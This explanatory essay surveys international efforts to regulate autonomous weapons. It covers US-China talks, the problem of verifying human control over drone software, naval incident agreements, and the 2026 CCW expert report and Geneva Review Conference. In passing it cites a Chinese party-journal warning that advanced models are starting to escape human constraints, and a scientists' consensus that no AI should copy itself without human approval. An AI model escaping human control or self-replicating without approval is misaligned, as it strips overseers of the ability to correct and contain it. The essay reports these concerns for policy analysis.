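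China has published principles but no known counterpart to Directive 3000.09. A paper it submitted to UN talks in 2022 describes the "unacceptable" autonomous weapon by five features: it is lethal, it operates without human involvement from start to finish, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, almost nothing qualifies, since any weapon with an off switch would be excluded. China's army may well have stricter internal rules, because its leaders have their own reasons to want weapons they can control. Outsiders cannot read any such rules, and no Chinese legislator is known to be notified when a general waives them.

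## What states have agreed and what they could verify

Governments can ask about each other's rules even when they cannot read them. Kissinger and Graham Allison proposed that the United States and China start this way in an October 2023 essay, published a month before President Biden was due to host Xi Jinping in California. They urged the two leaders to talk privately about the dangers each saw in AI and what each was doing about them. A joint group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise both governments, and each country would have a national commission to study the problem. There might eventually be an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

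The leaders have done the most. Biden and Xi agreed that November to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. Xi and Biden later affirmed human control over nuclear decisions. By the American account, Xi has also reached a looser understanding with President Trump about major military operations. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which also fits the proposal. No public account of these commitments mentions a way for either side to check whether the other is keeping them.

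The scientists have met only unofficially. Western and Chinese researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, have agreed on several things no AI should do, such as copying itself without human approval. They could agree more easily than officials because they did not represent any armed forces. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has announced a commission with the task Kissinger and Allison proposed, and no international agency inspects AI. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 but restricted it to non-military questions.

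Concern in Beijing may make further talks easier. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced models were starting to escape human constraints and that runaway growth in AI's abilities might endanger humanity. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered this the strongest language on the subject in any Chinese publication of such authority. The essay does not set policy, and it is about models escaping control rather than officers approving strikes. But if the party fears losing control of AI, it has a reason to keep people in command of its weapons regardless of what the United States does.

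### Missiles and software updates

The IAEA can track nuclear material because a bomb needs material that is scarce, heavy and radioactive. Its inspectors use seals, cameras and scales to try to detect the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one weapon. The IAEA does not count the nuclear powers' missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's, with satellites and later with inspectors on each other's bases. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American inspectors could pick a Russian missile and count the warheads on it.

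An agency modelled on the IAEA could count AI chips in large data centres, but it would learn little about human control, because the software that lets a drone choose its own target can run on a computer smaller than a playing card.

Removing the approval step may take no more than an update to that software. Suppose a treaty allowed only drones that wait for a pilot's approval, and a country secretly removed this requirement from 5% of a large fleet. If inspectors tested 50 drones at random, their chance of finding at least one violation would be

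1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A country could load the permitted software onto every drone the day before inspectors arrived and replace it after they left. Inspecting missiles would be more reassuring, since nobody can fit extra warheads to a whole arsenal overnight.

Negotiators of the 1979 SALT II treaty faced a milder version of this problem. The treaty limited bombers armed with long-range cruise missiles and relied on visible features to show what each aircraft could do. A drone with no computer capable of recognising images would pass a similar test. But a rule requiring all drones to pass would also ban those that steer themselves to a vehicle the pilot has already marked, and Ukraine depends on those drones. They may have exactly the same hardware as drones that search for their own targets.

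### What an outsider could check

A government could declare which of its weapons can select targets, who approved them and how often officials have waived the rules. Foreign analysts could compare the declaration with budgets, export brochures and wreckage. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence examined a Russian V2U attack drone and reported finding an Nvidia computer, which it believed allowed the drone to pick targets on its own. Analysts can use a find like that to refute a claim that a drone is purely remote-controlled, but not to establish whether a pilot chose the target in a particular attack.

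Governments could also let observers watch tests in which a weapon does not fire until someone approves. To show that troops later use the same software, a government could give inspectors the software's hash, a short string of characters that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could compare it with the hash on a fielded drone without reading the code. But they would have to trust the device that reports the hash, and in a war like Ukraine's the software changes so often that a new hash would prove very little.

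Hashes are more promising for logs. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep sealed records of each attack and deposit the hashes. If someone later disputed a strike, the army could open that one record, and investigators could confirm that nobody had changed it since. They still could not tell whether the entry was true when the system made it, or how long the officer named in it had looked at the target.

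A weapon's behaviour at sea or in the air is easier to observe, but its reaction time can only disprove a claim that a human approved the shot. If a ship's gun fires a fifth of a second after a drone turns towards it, nobody approved that shot. If it fires after eight seconds, an officer may have approved it, or the designers may have added a delay.

None of these methods does much to verify how target lists are made. When an officer approves a name, the aircraft, the bomb and the crater look the same whether software or a person proposed it. Only someone with access to the headquarters' records could tell the difference, and governments guard those records closely. As the expert group on autonomous weapons was finishing its work in September 2026, Turkey said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

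### Rules for ships and hotlines

Rivals can agree on how their forces should behave without inspecting each other's software. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit where they also signed their first limits on strategic arms. It barred crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and required them to keep a safe distance while spying on those ships and to use agreed signals. Naval officers met every year to go through complaints. The agreement did not limit weapons, and captains could see whether the other side's ships were following it.

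Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Its rules might require an armed uncrewed boat to display a signal marking it as uncrewed and to stay 500 metres from foreign warships. They might also require a person to answer any radio call about the boat within two minutes. A foreign captain could test that last rule at any time by calling. An answer would show that someone was on watch, but not that that person could stop the boat from firing.

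Such rules prevent accidents better than they prevent deliberate provocation. In 1988, while the agreement was in force, two Soviet ships intentionally bumped American warships in the Black Sea. The United States and China adopted comparable rules for ships in 2014 and for aircraft in 2015, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft between 2021 and 2023. China objects to the patrols themselves, so it gains less from making them safe. States may be more tempted to harass uncrewed craft, because there is no crew at risk. In 2016 a Chinese navy crew lifted an American underwater drone out of the South China Sea and kept it for five days.

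A hotline helps once something has gone wrong. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, because messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship Liberty by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders why American carrier aircraft were heading towards the fighting. A government whose drones had misfired could send the same kind of message, and its rival could use it without reading any code. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

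### The expert report of September 2026

Most governments also want written rules for the weapons themselves. Since 2014 they have discussed these under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols on particular weapons to the CCW, and each state decides which protocols to join. States have adopted five so far, the newest in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

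On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the CCW's expert group agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result a week later, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirm that the law of armed conflict applies to it. They call for enough control and human judgment to keep the weapon's use lawful, steps to reduce risk throughout its life, and continued human accountability. Italy's delegate said that control may be direct or indirect. Under that reading, a commander could set limits without ever seeing the target.

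The definition is probably the most useful part. The expert group's *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025), a draft from the previous December, described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Setting the target's parameters in advance did not exclude a weapon from the definition. In September the chair stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself would therefore count even if doctrine forbids crews to use it that way, which closes the gap that Tan found in the American directive.

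Like the directive, the chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a whole class of them. The definition excludes software that only ranks targets for an officer.

The group reached consensus partly by removing parts of the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes to a text that had taken three years to prepare. Panama said it lacked guidance on how to exercise judgment and control in practice, and France listed tests, reviews of modified weapons and limits on systems that alter their own mission parameters as work still to be done. Turkey joined the consensus only on the understanding that the word "must" created no new duties and that nobody had to control a weapon directly at every moment.

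### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties then had to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

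A clear majority backed the 2028 deadline early in the conference week, which began in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then weakened. By Thursday evening all the main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia would not accept this, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

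Jurist reported that the final document gives the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterward whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Press accounts of the outcome differed. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune was headlined *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), while Bot Mutiny, relying on the Guardian, titled its report *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

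The verb in the new mandate matters less than the absence of a word such as "convention". In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's request, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later states had a binding treaty. The new mandate leaves open whether the result will be legally binding, so any party can refuse a binding text in 2028 after two years of work on it.

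### What the governments want

States disagree mainly about whether existing law is enough. The United States thinks it is, and at the conference it favoured voluntary norms over a treaty. In September its delegate praised the definition and the passages on human judgment, and asked for several more years of expert work on how the law applies. The delegate also proposed that states tell one another how they carry out their legal duties, as a way to build confidence. These exchanges would be voluntary, but they would give rivals more information than they have now.

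Russia agrees that existing law is sufficient and says autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It accepts that human control is an important part of obeying the law but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. The head of its delegation reportedly said in November that Moscow had not authorized him to accept any negotiations. Russia has an obvious reason to avoid limits on drones because it is using them in its war with Ukraine, though Ukraine has the same reason.

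China's position is harder to classify. In September its delegate supported the continued development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. This is more supportive than the American or Russian position, but it commits China to little while China's own definition of an unacceptable weapon excludes any weapon that can be switched off.

European governments differ over how firmly to insist on binding rules. Austria argues that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. It joined Belgium and Ireland in demanding a protocol within a year. Switzerland also wants binding law but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. France said the mandate could be for negotiations, but added that it would work for something everyone could accept. Britain also put consensus first.

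The seven states behind the one-year proposal have the better argument about whether existing law is clear. The talks have shown that people applying the law reach different answers, contrary to what the American and Russian position assumes. Because lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack, a commander who releases a drone over a district for a week may be acting lawfully on one reading and unlawfully on another. The opponents have a stronger argument when they doubt that a treaty would be obeyed, since nobody has explained how to verify one.

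### One objection is enough

In practice, the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia's objection kept the others from writing a protocol under the CCW's name, which they could later have presented as the accepted standard. Russia would have been bound by that protocol only if it chose to join.

India, Japan, South Korea and South Africa still prefer the CCW because the main military powers belong to it. South Korea also warned that rival sets of rules would weaken each other. Their argument for including the main powers is serious, since rules that bind only countries without such weapons would change little on a battlefield. It becomes less persuasive the longer those powers use their membership to block any rules.

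Support for a treaty is less firm than some figures make it look. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution asked for "an instrument", which need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding one (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). At the conference, it counted 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

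### The prohibitions the ICRC wants

The ICRC has the most developed proposal for what a treaty should contain. In 2024 its president asked for bans on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those too unpredictable for their users to foresee what they will do, with restrictions on all others. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed adding to the experts' draft a ban on systems "designed or used to target humans directly" and a rule that other systems could target only objects that are military by nature. Without the words "or used", an army could buy a weapon designed to hunt vehicles and send it after people. The ICRC has also long sought limits on where, for how long and on what scale such weapons operate, and a requirement that a person be able to intervene.

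These rules would allow a ship's anti-missile gun and a drone that hunts tanks over an empty plain, but they would ban a drone that hunts soldiers, however accurate it was. The ban on unpredictable weapons is the hardest to apply, because the treaty would have to specify how much testing makes a weapon predictable enough.

States have obeyed a weapons ban without inspectors before. In 1995 the parties to the CCW prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made much use of them, and no army is known to have used them widely since. But blinding lasers were never very useful, and doctors could easily recognise their victims. Autonomous drones are useful, and investigators cannot tell from a body whether a pilot or a program chose the target. They could examine wreckage, intercepted signals and the training of captured crews. A single strike would rarely be enough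 to prove a violation, but a pattern of attacks in places where no radio link could work would be good evidence.

### Votes, declarations and summits

The annual UN resolutions on autonomous weapons have become more specific, but none sets out what an army's officers must do. In the first, in 2023, the General Assembly mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In 2025 it called on the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations", after a committee vote in which Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 states in favour. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and against those of 2025 and 2026.

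The US government launched its own text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in February 2023 and revised it that November. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train personnel to guard against automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final one does not.

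The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. The call to action from the first, at The Hague in 2023, included a request for human oversight that accounts for people's limited time and capacity, which is more realistic than most official language on the subject. The United States and China both supported it. China declined to endorse the Seoul summit's text in 2024. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 governments signed, and the United States and China were not among them.

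| Text | What it asks about human control | Does it reach decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, 2023–2026 | Discussion, and since 2025 a move towards negotiations | No |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | Respect for existing law whenever armed forces use AI | Yes; it focuses on uses other than autonomous weapons |
| CCW elements, 2026 | Enough control and judgment to keep the weapon's use lawful | Not when a person makes the attack |
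| Political Declaration, 2023 | A human chain of command, training and an off switch; no approval of each strike | Yes |
| Summit texts, 2023–2026 | Human responsibility and appropriate involvement | Yes |

None of these texts is legally binding. Those that cover target lists also have the fewest provisions that anyone could check. Under the Political Declaration, for example, governments should train officers to guard against automation bias, but need not report how many wrong targets those officers catch. A government could publish the share caught in exercises without revealing any targets or code. Others could not confirm the figure, but a government that did not publish one would at least have to explain why.

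### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states which want one will now have to pursue it elsewhere. States have done this with other weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within a week the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. States also negotiated the ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the CCW, after talks there produced only partial limits.

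A weapons ban can have an effect without the largest powers, but its members may leave when they feel threatened. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, yet most other countries stopped making and trading mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they wanted mines on their borders with Russia and Belarus. Countries that expect to face Russian drones could likewise leave a ban on autonomous weapons.

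A treaty among willing states could still restrict supply. Many of the cameras, chips and motors in military drones come from companies in countries that favour binding rules. Members could refuse to export parts for weapons that target people, and customs officers can check parts more easily than inspectors can examine another army's software. But small drones use many of the same components as phones and toys, so determined buyers would find other suppliers, and the ban would mostly raise their costs.
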